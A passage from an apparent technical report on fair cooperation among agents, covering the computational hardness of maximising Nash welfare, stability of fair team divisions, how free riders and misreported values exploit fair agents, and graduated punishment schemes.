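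Pagano and Schlenga offer a fast algorithm for this friends-and-enemies case, but its guarantee is weak. With n agents, the best possible Nash welfare is at most n − 1 times what the algorithm achieves. Any division that leaves nobody alone meets this guarantee, because each agent gets at least 1 and no agent can get more than n − 1. With ten agents, the guarantee allows a result that is only one-ninth of the best.

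For general values, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 1.0000759 of the best Nash welfare. That factor is so close to 1 that the result leaves open whether a fast algorithm could always come within, say, 1% of the optimum.

A fast algorithm can find the best division into teams if each team has at most two members, but the problem is NP-hard if the limit is three. The problem is also easy if there are at most two teams, but with a limit of three teams, no fast algorithm can guarantee any approximation unless P = NP.

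A designer who chooses Nash welfare here also gives up some stability. When agents value each other equally, a division with the highest total payoff is always an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by moving to another team. The division with the highest Nash welfare is stable only in the weaker sense that any agent that gains by moving harms someone on the team it leaves.

For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 are worth 1 to each other, agents 2 and 3 are worth 10, and agents 3 and 4 are worth 1. Agents 2 and 4 are indifferent to each other. Agent 1 strongly dislikes agents 3 and 4, and they strongly dislike agent 1. Nash welfare is highest when agent 1 is with agent 2 and agent 3 is with agent 4, which gives everyone 1. Agent 2 could raise its payoff to 10 by joining agents 3 and 4, leaving agent 1 alone with nothing, so the fair division lasts only if agent 2 is willing to stay.

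### Selfish agents among fair ones

De Jong and Tuyls drop the assumption that every agent follows the fairness model. How much a fair agent then loses depends on its welfare function. For example, one fair agent with 10 dollars might play the four-player public goods game with three agents that never contribute.

| The fair agent maximises | It contributes | It ends with | Each free rider ends with |
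|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Egalitarian welfare | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Nash welfare protects the fair agent no more than the plain sum does here. Under either, the agent keeps giving because each dollar benefits three others and only the agent loses. An egalitarian agent stops because contributing would make it the worst-off player. It would still cooperate with two other egalitarian agents, even alongside a single free rider.

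Putting less weight on others (a lower λ) also helps. Under the February 2026 objective, the fair agent contributes nothing if λ is 1/3 or less. At 0.7, the value that did best in Cleanup, it contributes 7.1 dollars and ends with about 6.5.

A central program can be exploited in a different way, because it relies on what the agents report. In the example with totals of 10 and 2, the poorer agent gets the resource if β is 0.3 and δ is 0.5. But if the richer agent claims that the resource is worth 8 rather than 4, the richer agent gets it. Pagano and Schlenga point out that Nash welfare protects against the simplest version of this trick, in which an agent inflates all its values by the same factor. An agent could still exaggerate how much it wants one thing compared with another.

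Agents that share losses can be exploited too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that takes on enough of its partner's loss will cooperate whatever the partner does. If the partner ignores the loss passed to it and defects, it loses nothing and the cooperator loses 4.

De Jong and Tuyls used gradual punishment to discourage free riding. Each extra unit the lower contributor puts in reduces its payoff before fines by 0.25 and its expected fine by 0.3, so even a selfish agent has a reason to match its partner. If the partner contributes 8, the agent earns 4 by matching it and 3.6 by contributing nothing.

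The punishment therefore works on selfish agents, but it encourages them to match each other's contributions at any level. If both agents contribute nothing, there is no gap to punish, and an agent that contributes alone loses money. This fits the paper's finding that average contributions were higher when some agents always contributed everything.

The punishment also has to be reliable. If an agent missed one gap in five, the expected fine would fall from 0.3 to 0.24 per unit, and contributing nothing would again bring a higher reward than contributing.
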